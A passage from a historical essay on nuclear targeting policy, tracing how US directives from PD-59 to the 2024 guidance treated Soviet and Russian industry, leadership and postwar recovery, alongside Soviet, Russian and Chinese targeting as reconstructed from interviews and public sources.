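Slocombe also said that no one could usefully measure the difference between attacking recovery and attacking cities and industry in general. Foster's panel had expected research to identify the targets that mattered most to recovery, but seven years later the officials in charge of the policy could not distinguish the resulting attack from the kind it was supposed to replace. They now held Soviet industry at risk as a whole, apart from war-supporting industry.

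### What PD-59 changed

Carter signed PD-59 on July 25, 1980, replacing NSDM-242. Brown had already publicly named the new approach the "countervailing strategy". Its central idea was that an enemy considering an attack should see no outcome it could plausibly call a victory.

The Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59* contains nearly the whole text of the directive. The word "recovery" does not appear in the published text. Carter told planners to make it possible to aim a first response mainly at "military and control targets". They had to cover nuclear forces, military command and communications, all other military forces, and industry that immediately supported military operations. For general industry and the political control system, they had to prepare options that a president could carry out at once or withhold for a relatively long time. The reserve force was to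 grow over the next two years.

A month later Brzezinski compared NSDM-242 and PD-59 for Carter. He said NSDM-242 had put most emphasis on the resources for postwar recovery, which he equated with cities and industry. PD-59 kept that emphasis "insofar as it retains the SIOP", but shifted it to military forces, command and communications, and war-supporting industry in all other targeting, and within the SIOP after the recovery targets had been hit.

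This is good evidence that recovery targets still had top priority in the SIOP in August 1980. It fits less well with PD-59 itself, which lets a president leave general industry until last. Brzezinski was probably describing the existing plan, not the one Carter had ordered, which no one had yet written. He also had a reason to stress how much had changed, since he thought Carter deserved public credit for a major revision of strategy. Brown, by contrast, told the Naval War College that the policy was "not new" and had evolved from earlier decisions.

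The SIOP survived partly for bureaucratic reasons. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant and the main White House drafter, would have liked to get rid of it. He wanted commanders to find targets during a war, strike them and look again, which would have been more useful against moving armies than against factories. But he knew the Strategic Air Command would resist strongly, so he included preplanned options so as not to "shock the SIOP people". The old plan's contents, including its recovery targets, therefore remained until the planners in Nebraska rewrote it.

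### From Carter's guidance to SIOP-6

Brown signed a new NUWEP on October 24, 1980. According to the National Security Archive, it included the building blocks, the reserve force and the ability to design attacks at short notice. The government has redacted everything in it about target categories. The document may have kept Schlesinger's 70 percent criterion and his rule about the 250 largest Soviet urban areas, although Carter's directive contains neither.

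Reagan replaced PD-59 a year later with National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13). Its text, which survives as the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, set a general order of priority for assigning weapons: nuclear forces, national leadership, other military forces, industry giving immediate support to military operations, and finally the "industrial economic base". Planners had to design the attacks on leadership and the industrial base so that a president could hold them back for a protracted period.

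| Guidance | Resources for recovery, or general industry | War-supporting industry | National leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUWEP, 1974 | First claim on weapons | Moderate damage to about 70 percent | Attack as far as necessary or practicable |
| PD-59, 1980 | Separate options, prompt or withheld | One of four military categories | Separate options, prompt or withheld |
| NSDD-13, 1981 | Fifth of five priorities, designed for withholding | Fourth priority | Second priority, designed for withholding |

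Planners who assigned weapons to industry last could still have destroyed much of it with whatever weapons remained. The 1971 plan had shown that industry took relatively few weapons to destroy.

The later chronology is less clear. The Archive refers to a Reagan NUWEP of 1982, whereas the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) dates Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger's new policy to July 1983. According to the DIA, the Joint Chiefs had asked it to reassess targeting with the aim of denying Soviet war objectives, and accepted its findings in the spring of 1982. That aim suggests how far attention had moved from postwar rebuilding to the outcome of the war itself.

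In a September 1983 memorandum, *Single Integrated Operational Plan*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Weinberger that his staff had updated the handbook a president would use to choose an attack. The SIOP had a new structure, and the numbers of weapons and targets had changed. The date fits SIOP-6, the first new plan of the Reagan years. The memorandum gives no target counts, so there are no figures like Burr's for 1971 to show how many factories the new plan covered.

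Odom later wrote that NSDD-13 kept PD-59's general direction with less understanding of what it required, and that it had little effect. He was defending his own work, but the actual war plans support part of his complaint.

### The case for aiming at leaders

The argument for leadership targeting rests on the idea that a threat deters best if it endangers what the person deciding on war values most. In a message quoted in the New Zealand newspaper Press' *U.S. tries to calm N-strategy worries* (1980), Brown said that Soviet leaders most valued political and military control, military power, and the industry that could sustain military operations. The reviewers had similarly pointed to Soviet leaders' sensitivity about losing control over their own society.

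If this was right, threatening leaders' control of their country had two advantages over threatening its recovery. Leaders who might accept twenty years of rebuilding would still want to be in charge of it, and a government that had lost control of the country could not dominate the postwar world. An attack on leaders might also delay recovery, as Schlesinger had assumed in his guidance.

The evidence about Soviet values was thin. The Soviet Union had built many bunkers for its officials, but Carter signed a directive in 1980 to keep the presidency working under repeated nuclear attack, and few people would conclude from this that American leaders valued control above their country's survival. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, made a related point about the belief that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war. He noted that Soviet readers of American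 military writing could easily conclude the same about Washington. According to the National Security Archive, studies since the Cold War suggest that Shulman was right and that Soviet commanders had no working definition of victory.

A second idea was to threaten the unity of the Soviet state. Brown called it an interesting but untested "regionalizing" strategy, in which a retaliatory strike would isolate parts of the country from one another and from Moscow. Brzezinski wanted to know how the United States could do more damage to the "great Russians" and make Soviet leaders fear that the country would dissolve. David Aaron, his deputy, suggested studying strikes in Eastern Europe that might encourage countries there to break away.

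Brown raised several problems at the April 26 meeting. No one knew whether the regions would split off or rally around the government, and news of the strategy might lead Moscow to tighten its control in peacetime. The strategy also conflicted with recovery targeting, because the United States would have to spare a region's cities and factories to encourage it to break away. If the region then stayed loyal, the Soviet Union could use them to keep fighting and to rebuild. Brown considered the matter somewhat academic as long as no one had worked out how to carry out such an attack. The published text of PD-59 does not mention the strategy.

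### Finding the leaders and ending the war

The practical objection to leadership targeting was that leaders move. Brown told the committee that the United States did not know where Soviet leaders would be in a war or how they would govern. The United States aimed at their peacetime offices and the bunkers it knew about, but there were probably others. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence officer, said that analysts kept finding new facilities, most of which had existed for some time, and that the Soviets were paying more attention to mobile and airborne command posts. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the question was whether the leaders would be there when the weapons arrived.

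Better intelligence and more accurate warheads would help against a bunker that analysts had found, but not against an aircraft or an undiscovered shelter. Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, thought that leadership and communications would be fragile in both countries, so an attack might disrupt the government even if it missed many officials. This is plausible, but no one could guarantee a president that an attack would have this effect.

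Other critics worried about what would happen if the attack succeeded. Aaron asked whether it would be wise to destroy Moscow's ability to hold back its own forces, which might then fire automatically. After newspapers reported on PD-59 in August 1980, Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to end the war.

Slocombe replied in 1979 that attackers could distinguish military command from national political leadership. Brown added that a strike on command systems might prevent the Soviet Union from using its reserve weapons efficiently. PD-59 and NSDD-13 offered another answer, the withhold, which allowed a president to spare the political leadership while attacking military targets. According to the White House text, this would leave the Soviets enough of a control structure to have a strong incentive to end the conflict.

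The withhold is a reasonable answer to Stone, but it makes the leaders harder to find. Brown had observed that a successful attack on them seemed to require very early strikes. Waiting would give them time to disperse, but striking early might leave the president with no one to negotiate with. Sparing the leaders also wouldn't help much if the first attack destroyed the communications they needed to order a ceasefire, and military communications ranked with the nuclear forces at the top of Reagan's list.

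The third worry was that the policy would encourage early use of nuclear weapons. Shulman warned that the reported emphasis on leaders and command systems would make the Soviets feel more vulnerable and add to instability. If Soviet leaders expected to die in the first minutes of a war, they would have a reason to fire on warning of an attack or earlier. Herbert Scoville, a former government official, feared that less terrible options would make Americans less inhibited about using the weapons.

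Defenders of PD-59 argued that doubt about the American response was the greater danger. Brzezinski (1980), in *Nuclear Employment Policy*, wanted the Soviets and the allies to see that the United States would not be "paralyzed in a crisis between cataclysmic options and capitulation." The political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had worked for Carter's National Security Council, said in The Harvard Crimson's *local experts disagree on nuclear strategy* that the change allowed a "measured, moderate response." His argument is a better defense of striking military targets than of striking leaders. Shulman's concern had no good answer, because Soviet leaders could see the American weapons that threatened them but not the withholds in the plan.

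### Paper withholds

Military planners did not give presidents the choices that PD-59 and NSDD-13 described. Burr reports that commanders followed the guidance loosely at best and that civilian leaders did not know this. All the plan's attack options were large, and even those that supposedly withheld strikes on cities would have destroyed them. A president who tried to spare Soviet industry in the early 1980s, so that he could threaten it later, would probably have destroyed much of it, because so many factories stood in or near those cities.

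Frank Miller, a Pentagon official, and his analysts discovered this when they gained access to the targeting data in the mid-1980s. With Weinberger's support, they wrote guidance for a real city withhold and for smaller options, and changed the arrangements for the secure reserve force. The reserve outlasted the Reagan administration, and *Strategic Weapons*, a 1991 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, still lists it among the requirements in presidential guidance.

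The presidential directives PD-59 and NSDD-13 gave Soviet general industry a lower priority as a target and no longer told planners to lengthen the time the Soviet Union would need to rebuild. General industry remained in the plans, ranked last in 1981, and Soviet leaders still had to expect its destruction in an all-out war. The censored parts of the later NUWEPs could still contain an instruction to delay recovery, though it would have had little support in the presidential directives. Reagan's directive, NSDD-13, mentions postwar recovery only once, as something that strategic defenses would make more likely for the United States.

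## What Soviet war plans aimed at

By 1981 American presidential guidance no longer included the goal of lengthening Soviet recovery. It is harder to establish whether Soviet planners ever tried to lengthen American recovery, because the Soviet war plans are still secret. Historians rely instead on Soviet military writing, American intelligence estimates, Warsaw Pact records and the memories of retired officers. These sources show fairly well what the Soviet Union would have attacked, but they contain much less evidence about why.

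### The evidence

In 1990 John Hines, an American specialist on the Soviet military, began interviewing retired Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reported the results to the Pentagon. In his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) used the same interviews to test American estimates.

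Of the men he interviewed, General Andrian Danilevich and Vitalii Tsygichko said the most about targeting. Danilevich served from 1964 to 1990 on the General Staff, which planned Soviet operations, and led the team that wrote its secret manual on strategy. Tsygichko built mathematical models of war for Soviet military intelligence.

Hines asked different people the same questions, kept them apart where he could and interviewed the best informed several times. Their accounts largely agreed with lectures from the General Staff's academy that an Afghan colonel had copied in the mid-1970s. But the men were often recalling events from twenty or more years earlier, and Hines could not check their accounts against Soviet documents because the archives had released almost nothing dated after 1963. Some answers were also unhelpful. For example, Danilevich answered "Yes" when Hines asked whether Soviet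 retaliation would have struck missile silos or only softer military targets and economic infrastructure.

Soviet writing from the early 1960s is more sweeping. An article in the files of the CIA (1961) quotes a speech in which Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, predicted that every capital and every large industrial or administrative center would be attacked in the first minutes of a war. He was describing what all the warring countries would suffer, not listing Soviet targets. Another article in the CIA (1961) files says a few tens of large missiles could destroy a country of under 300,000 square kilometers. Both Britain and West Germany were smaller than that. The article counts missiles per country and does not consider which industries mattered most.

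American estimates are better evidence of what Americans feared than of what the Soviets planned. The CIA's history *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* acknowledges that analysts sometimes judged Soviet intentions by the worst case instead of the most likely one. Hines, who had worked among these analysts, recalled that the evidence was deeply ambiguous and that people on both sides of the debate disliked hearing that.

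The Warsaw Pact records mostly concern war in Europe. Some analysts took East German papers on military exercises as proof that the Pact planned to strike first with nuclear weapons. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Hines's team thought these analysts had confused an unprovoked first strike with a preemptive one. In either case, the papers provide little evidence about which American factories the Soviet Union would have destroyed.

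### A few hundred missiles

Danilevich told Hines that in Khrushchev's time the Soviet Union could launch only 200 to 250 missiles at the United States. They would have missed their aim points by two or three kilometers, and some carried warheads of 8 or 10 megatons. Planners aimed all of them at the biggest cities, such as New York, Washington and Los Angeles. The 60 medium-range missiles meant for Cuba would have extended the attack to nearly every city of 300,000 to 400,000 people.

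Many airfields, communications centers and arms factories were in or near cities, so they did not need separate missiles. Danilevich said the attack would destroy them incidentally. American planners benefited from the same kind of proximity when they targeted Soviet industry.

Almost 80 percent of the Soviet warheads would have exploded on the ground to spread fallout. The planners expected radiation to eventually kill most or all of the American population. Nobody had studied whether the fallout would also reach the Soviet Union.

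Such an attack would have set back American recovery enormously, but Soviet planners did not need a theory of recovery to design it. Their missiles were few and inaccurate and carried very large warheads, so big cities were the obvious targets.

The early missiles also took five or six hours to fuel and another two or three to fit with warheads. They would probably not have survived long enough to retaliate, so Soviet doctrine in the 1960s relied on preemption.

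### Thousands of warheads

Danilevich placed the turning point between 1973 and 1975. New missiles carried several warheads, each with its own target, and the number of warheads rose eight- to tenfold. Planners could now target towns of 50,000 people, and later towns of 10,000. Crews could launch within minutes and switch quickly between stored sets of targets, so the General Staff could prepare different attacks for different circumstances.

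In a preemptive strike, most Soviet warheads would go to American missile silos, airfields, command centers and naval bases, to weaken American retaliation. The rest would go to cities, and Danilevich said there were more than enough for every city. In a retaliatory strike, the American silos would already be empty, so the missiles aimed at them would switch automatically to cities, hitting large ones harder and adding smaller ones as targets.

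Tsygichko described retaliation differently from Danilevich. The plan he knew, which the military updated every six months, targeted airfields, ports, command posts, and political and economic infrastructure such as transport networks and fuel supply lines. The two accounts overlap, since ports and rail junctions are often in cities, but they suggest different priorities. Hines notes that Tsygichko may not have had access to the decisions of the officers who planned strategic strikes, so Danilevich's account is probably more reliable.

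Tsygichko's list still comes closer than anything else in the interviews to describing an attack on recovery assets. The motive is unclear, because a country needs fuel and transport both to mobilize an army and to rebuild. Neither man's list includes electric power.

The navy had a more explicitly economic task. Danilevich said its main objective became destroying the enemy's military-industrial potential. Under the later doctrine of retaliation, missile submarines also formed a strategic reserve with no preset targets. Commanders could direct them by remote signal against the most important cities and military sites still standing.

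Around 1980 the Soviet leadership renounced preemption, although Hines concludes that the military never quite gave up the option. The doctrine became more defensive, but a general war would now follow the retaliatory plan, which assigned a larger share of the warheads to cities. In the same years the General Staff began planning limited strikes in Europe that would usually spare cities. The table lists the main targets as Danilevich and Tsygichko described them.

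| Plan | Main targets | Industry and other economic targets |
|---|---|---|
| General attack, 1960s | Largest cities and administrative centers | Destroyed along with the cities |
| Preemptive strike, from about 1973–75 | Silos, airfields, command centers, naval bases | Destroyed in the cities, which received a smaller share of warheads |
| Retaliatory strike, from about 1973–75 | Cities, including small ones; airfields, ports and command posts | Destroyed in the cities, along with transport networks and fuel supply lines |
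| Limited strikes, 1980s | Troops, airfields, control centers, missile fields | Usually none; some cities in exchanges of up to 100 warheads |

### Winning, or destroying

William T. Lee, an American analyst of Soviet forces, was among those who argued that Soviet planners chose economic targets to win the war and dominate the world afterward. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force held similar views. In a 1976 intelligence estimate quoted by Hines, they said they believed Soviet leaders considered it possible to fight a nuclear war and keep enough resources to dominate the postwar period. The State Department's intelligence bureau refused to describe Soviet objectives as winning or surviving such a war.

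In *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development*, a Cold War article put online decades later, McConnell (2011) describes a widespread Western view that Soviet doctrine had changed little since the early 1960s and still concentrated on fighting and winning an all-out nuclear war. The interviews contradict this view, at least on the choice of targets and the use of limited strikes.

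Danilevich's testimony partly supports the idea that Soviet officers hoped to win. He said the General Staff had once thought it could strike the Americans and then win through its general superiority, and that until the early 1980s people accepted that survival was possible. Burr and Savranskaya go further than his testimony when they write that no one in the leadership believed in survival.

Other evidence points the other way. In June 1968 the head of the leading missile research institute told a meeting attended by the defense minister that the Soviet Union could not win, even if it struck first. According to Tsygichko, planners had no working definition of victory and concentrated on how much destruction they could inflict. They hoped some "pockets" of civilization would survive in the Soviet Union.

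Officials may have believed different things partly because they had seen different damage estimates. In 1972 the General Staff showed Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, a model of an American first strike using 70 percent of the US strategic arsenal. In the model, the attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of industrial capacity. Danilevich told Hines that the authorities suppressed the study to protect morale. In later models, analysts assumed that some warheads would miss or fail to explode, which made the predicted damage look more bearable. An officer who saw only the later results could have been sincerely optimistic.

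Even if Soviet leaders hoped to dominate the postwar world, that does not show that they chose American targets with recovery in mind. The 1976 estimate concerned the resources the Soviet Union would keep, which it could have preserved by destroying American missiles before launch or by protecting its own people and plants through civil defense.

The rival reading, that the Soviet Union planned broad destruction in retaliation, fits the interviews better. Hines concludes that Soviet deterrence rested on the threat of a crushing retaliatory strike against both military and civilian targets. Lee's reading is more plausible for a preemptive strike, where planners had a military reason to favor some targets over others. But for that case Danilevich described a choice between weapons and cities, and he did not describe planners ranking industries by their value for rebuilding.

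### Calculating American recovery

Soviet analysts had some of the skills they would have needed to estimate American recovery. In 1979 the Communist Party's Central Committee ordered a study of the Soviet economy after an American book forecast a bleak future for it. Tsygichko helped design the models. The researchers examined the balance between sectors of the Soviet economy, then compared that economy with those of the United States, Japan and Western Europe. They put Soviet national output at about 40 percent of the American level and found that the gap was widening.

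The work resembled the input-output analysis behind many American recovery models, but it dealt with peacetime growth. From 1980, Tsygichko also directed a study of whether China could threaten the Soviet Union. Its 59 analysts modeled China's economy, mobilization, transport and ability to fight a regional war, leaving out nuclear weapons, and concluded that China could not.

The 1972 exercise did deal with nuclear war, but Danilevich reported only its immediate losses. The figure of 80 million deaths is close to the 82 million that American planners estimated in the same year, although the Americans assumed that the Soviet Union would strike first. Danilevich said that retaliation would have been even more lethal to the United States. He did not say how long either country would need to rebuild.

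He worried about American industry because it would support the war effort, a concern that would have ended with the fighting. In a long conventional war, he expected the Soviet Union to lose about 20,000 tanks a year and build 10,000 to 12,000. A modern tank needed parts from 340 plants, compared with four for the main Soviet tank of the Second World War. Soviet factories would be under constant conventional attack, while American factories would be out of reach and could expand production. The General Staff responded by stockpiling extra tanks in peacetime.

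No Soviet criterion for delaying American recovery is known, though one may exist in the closed archives. When Danilevich explained target selection to Hines in some detail, he focused mainly on the size of cities, the enemy's remaining weapons and the spread of fallout. So recovery was probably not a major consideration, at least for the General Staff.

The lack of such a criterion could have mattered after an American first strike. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed a scientific committee of the Soviet missile forces, calculated that only 2 percent of Soviet missiles could still be launched after a full-scale attack. The missile forces' research institute estimated 10 percent. Danilevich put the later arsenal at 12,000 warheads, so these shares would leave between 240 and 1,200. Both totals are rough because missiles carried different numbers of warheads and the estimates may predate the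 full arsenal.

The MIT group's hypothetical attack on American fuel supplies used 239 weapons. If the group's model was even partly right, a small surviving Soviet force could have delayed American recovery for years by hitting refineries, ports and pipelines. In Danilevich's account, the Soviets would have fired their surviving weapons at cities instead. This would have killed many more people but destroyed only the refineries near those cities.

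### Factories in Western Europe

The American Joint Chiefs worried that the Soviet army would seize European industry and use it to rebuild. The Soviet Union would have needed to capture the factories in working order to do this.

Soviet plans in the early 1960s were unsuited to targeting an adversary's postwar recovery. Missiles with warheads of about two megatons would have struck strongpoints across Europe, and armies would then have advanced 40 to 100 kilometers a day through the ruins. The General Staff expected the whole operation to take no more than ten days.

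By the mid-1980s the General Staff thought its armies could reach the English Channel quickly without a massive nuclear war in Europe. Such an advance would have left many more factories standing. The officers gave military and environmental reasons for the change. Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet models of a war in Central Europe simulated using a fifth of the nuclear weapons deployed there. In the models, the explosions threw millions of tons of toxic material into the air and made military operations impossible. Strikes on NATO's airfields alone would have contaminated Eastern Europe and parts of the Soviet Union.

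Planners also gradually gave up ground bursts during the 1970s because of fallout. Danilevich told Hines that when they compared their forecasts with actual explosions, the contamination had often gone somewhere other than predicted. The officers did not give capturing useful industry as a reason for trying to win quickly with conventional weapons, though such a victory might well have achieved it.

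### The two countries compared

Soviet and American war plans differed most clearly in their stated aims. In his 1974 guidance, Schlesinger told American planners to make the enemy's recovery take much longer. The Soviets aimed to make an American attack unthinkable by threatening devastating retaliation or, if war seemed certain, to weaken the attack before it came. These aims are closer to McNamara's assured destruction than to Schlesinger's policy.

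In practice, planners in both countries chose economic targets using things they could count. The Americans used a percentage of war-supporting industry and a list of urban areas ranked by economic worth. The Soviets targeted the most populous cities first and added smaller ones as their arsenal grew. The American method took more account of the economy, but neither method measured recovery.

Soviet planners did measure damage to missiles by time. Between 1964 and 1966 they set off explosives near full-size silos at a test site in Kazakhstan. They counted a missile as destroyed if its crew could no longer launch it within the prescribed time, then a matter of hours, even if the only fault was a jammed door. Hines writes that American planners wanted permanent damage that a satellite could see. The Soviet standard was a simple recovery criterion, since it depended on how long the enemy would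 need to get a weapon working again. Applying it to a whole economy would have required the kind of forecast that American analysts had failed to produce.

Leadership was a less distinct target in Soviet plans than in American ones. By 1981 it ranked second among American targeting priorities, on the theory that Soviet leaders valued control above almost everything else. Soviet planners targeted Washington from the start, but as one of several large cities, and later added command centers to the targets of a preemptive strike. Danilevich mentioned a "decapitation strike" to disable control systems, though it is unclear how far he was describing Soviet plans. Burr and Savranskaya list Soviet interest in such a strike as a question for further research.

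The evidence of how Soviet officials saw the American policy is much better. They read PD-59 as a plan for a surprise attack on their leadership, which bears out Shulman's warning that the policy would make them feel more vulnerable. They had been preparing for the loss of their commanders since the 1960s. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had very probably deployed missiles that would fly over the silo fields and transmit launch orders by radio.

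Engineers also designed an automatic trigger, known as the Dead Hand, for these command missiles. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and it would then fire the missiles if its sensors detected nuclear explosions. Hines heard conflicting accounts of whether it ever entered service. If it did, the Soviet Union could have retaliated even if the United States had killed every Soviet leader.

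## Economic targets after the Cold War, 1991–2026

While Hines was interviewing retired Soviet officers, the Pentagon was deleting targets in their country from its war plan. By the end of the 1990s, the American target list had shrunk by about four-fifths. In 2013 the US government stated publicly that every nuclear plan must comply with the law of war. Planners never removed industry entirely. They kept economic targets that had a military use, and a country would also need several of these to recover from a war.

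### From steel mills to power supply

A small team of senior Pentagon civilians finished a two-year review of the nuclear war plan in 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, the plan had assigned about 12,000 weapons to 8,500 targets, and the team cut well over 1,000 targets, perhaps more than 2,000. About 1,000 of the targets removed were in Eastern Europe, including steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia. The United States no longer regarded those countries as enemies, so removing the mills doesn't mean that planners had lost interest in steel. Inside the Soviet Union, the team removed doubtful targets, such as reserve airstrips and unmanned command posts. It also relaxed rules that had assigned four or more weapons to some bunkers.

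Much larger cuts followed. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, gives counts for the National Target Base, the list of potential nuclear targets.

| Date | Targets in the National Target Base |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 16,000 |
| End of the Cold War | 12,500 |
| After President Clinton's 1997 guidance | About 2,500 |

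About 2,000 of the last 2,500 targets were in Russia, 300 to 400 in China and 100 to 200 elsewhere. The newspaper's figure of 8,500 is lower than the 12,500 for roughly the same period, probably because it covers only the targets the plan would have struck in an all-out war. The 2,500 is approximate, since McKinzie and colleagues also write that the main counterforce option covered 1,000 to 1,200 targets, or about a third of the target base, which would make the total 3,000 or more.

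Clinton changed the guidance largely to fit a smaller arsenal. The target list had grown with the arsenal during the Cold War, and both were now shrinking. The administration was considering a treaty limit of 2,500 warheads, and military planners objected that they could not carry out Reagan's guidance with so few. Clinton's directive, PDD-60, dropped the requirement to be able to prevail in a long nuclear war but kept options for striking Russian leaders and nuclear forces.

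The plan still contained four major attack options. The smallest covered nuclear forces, the next added other military targets, the third added leadership, and only the largest also included the economy. Planners had used "nodal analysis", a search for the points on which a network depends, to reduce the economic targets from hundreds of factories to two groups: weapons assembly, and the production and distribution of energy.

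The planners were in effect looking for bottlenecks, and they arrived at energy, as the analysts who modeled recovery had before them. A weapons assembly plant does little besides support war, but fuel and electricity are needed to rebuild anything. The short list might therefore have delayed Russian recovery almost as much as the long one. This is an inference from the recovery models, and there is no public evidence that planners chose energy targets to delay recovery.

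### The guidance of 2013 and 2024

The Obama administration wrote in its 2013 report on nuclear employment that the United States would not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects. Planners had to distinguish military from civilian targets and keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. The first Trump administration kept these rules in 2020.

Biden reportedly issued new guidance in April 2024. Mount and Kristensen count it as the fourth revision since the Cold War in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (2024). The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) summarizes the guidance for the public. Planners had to keep counterforce capabilities, to reduce an enemy's ability to use nuclear weapons against the United States and its allies. They were not to rely on countervalue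 attacks or on minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough weapons to threaten an unacceptable loss. They also had to "hold at risk what adversaries value most" and ensure that all plans complied with the law of war.

An instruction to threaten what an enemy values could be called countervalue targeting if the term includes industry, but defenders of the policy use the term more narrowly. *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* (Soofer and Costlow, 2022) defines countervalue targeting as the targeting of population centers, which excludes strikes on arms factories or refineries.

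Independent analysts also think that industry stayed in the plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* estimated that American plans covered nuclear forces, command centers, leadership and war-supporting infrastructure, and that cities were off limits unless vital military targets were present. This exception could be wide, because many such targets are in or near cities.

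### When a factory is a lawful target

The best public evidence on how military lawyers treat economic targets comes from ten documents that US Strategic Command released in 2019. Hayes (2026), in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*, summarizes and quotes them. The lawyers held that no treaty or custom bans nuclear weapons as such, and that the same rules apply to them as to other weapons. A planner who wants to attack a factory has to answer three questions:

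1. Does the factory, by its nature, location, purpose or use, make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action?
2. Would destroying it bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time?
3. Would the expected harm to civilians be excessive compared with that advantage?

The lawyers regarded economic targets as generally civilian. The United States could strike one only if the target was linked to the enemy's military operations. Planners have to judge that link from intelligence, and if there is doubt about a site's military purpose, they have to treat it as civilian. The lawyers also distinguished military advantage from "coercive value", so the hope of frightening a government into surrender would not justify a strike.

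The table applies these rules to four kinds of facility. The middle two rows follow the lawyers' examples, and the others are inferences from the definition.

| Facility | Likely status under the American reading |
|---|---|
| Tank factory | Military target |
| Power station or oil facility | Often a military target, but planners must judge each case |
| Business that helps the military only by paying taxes | Normally civilian; some Pentagon handbooks allow an attack, but American and allied experts dispute this |
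| Cement works useful only for postwar rebuilding | Civilian |

The recovery targeting that Schlesinger ordered in 1974 would be hard to defend under these rules. Delaying an enemy's reconstruction improves the postwar balance of power, but it doesn't affect military action during the war. Carter's plan to hold general industry hostage has a similar problem, because its purpose was coercion. A planner can still target a refinery because it produces fuel for tanks, and the attack will delay recovery whether or not anyone intends it.

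The law also leaves much to judgment. According to one briefing, a site can lose its protection if it contributes to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, a term that could cover much of an economy. The Joint Staff once proposed treating civilian losses as excessive only if they showed total disregard for civilian safety. Under that standard, a refinery inside a large city might remain a lawful target for a nuclear weapon. The command's chief lawyer gave stricter advice in 1995, telling senior staff to choose the option with the fewest civilian casualties that still met the military need.

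Cities as such have firmer protection, since the lawyers insisted that civilians must never be the object of attack. But the United States has traditionally reserved a right of reprisal, under which it might answer an unlawful attack on its own civilians with an otherwise unlawful attack on the enemy's. *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Doctrine*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that customary law now forbids such reprisals and that the government should give up the claim. It also argues that attacking a military target in order to kill nearby civilians is illegal.

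### The 2026 strategy review

The second Trump administration chose a "nuclear strategy review" over a formal Nuclear Posture Review, the last of which dates from 2022. On August 5, 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed the results. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that they want more options for limited nuclear war, which probably means more short-range, low-yield weapons. Colby argued against relying on a plan in which "we blow up the world". Neither addressed whether the United States would deploy more strategic warheads.

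NBC News reported the same day that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation, here meaning the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) welcomes this change because the requirement for damage limitation has driven up the number of weapons for decades, but it opposes the additional tactical weapons. Supporters of a larger force believe that limited threats are credible only if the United States also has the advantage in an all-out war.

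Wilkins (2026), in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, reports that two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on November 24 to drop the plans. The Pentagon had not published the review by then. Colby and Correll did not mention economic targets in their reported remarks, so the 2024 report remains the latest public guide to how the United States treats such targets.

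### What Russia and China would attack

The public knows less about Russian and Chinese targeting. Both governments keep their plans secret, and neither has to summarize them for a legislature. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, requires forces that can inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor in any circumstances, but it doesn't list targets.

*Russian Strategy for Escalation Management*, a 2020 study by Michael Kofman, Anya Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds, describes a body of Russian military writing on limited strikes against critical military and economic sites. The strikes are meant to do enough damage to make an enemy back down, without the mass deaths that might provoke all-out retaliation. American lawyers would call much of this coercive value.

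In December 2024 the Financial Times described leaked Russian planning papers from 2013 and 2014 that listed 160 possible targets in Japan and South Korea. About half were military. The others included power stations, refineries, bridges, tunnels and a steelworks. Most of these would be recovery assets in a long war, but the stated purpose of hitting them was to stop troops from regrouping. The papers are good evidence that Russian officers consider civilian infrastructure a normal target in a regional war. Their age and focus on conventional missiles make them weak evidence about a nuclear attack on the United States.

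For most of its nuclear history, China had a small force and a policy of never using it first. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros describe a strategy of surviving an attack and then striking back at a few key points. Analysts usually infer that those points were cities, including their industry and government offices, because China had too few accurate missiles to do much damage to American silos. Soviet planners under Khrushchev had also chosen cities when they faced the same limits.

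The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military described a nuclear buildup ranging from low-yield precision weapons to missiles with multi-megaton warheads, which would let Chinese leaders choose among several levels of attack. With a larger force, China could continue to threaten cities while also targeting military bases, command centers or energy supplies. Whether it has done so is unknown, and no public document shows that either Russia or China measures an attack by how long it would delay American recovery.

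### Warheads and limits

The table below shows the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of the three arsenals in January 2025. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The last column also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,177 |
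| Russia | 1,718 | 4,309 | 5,459 |
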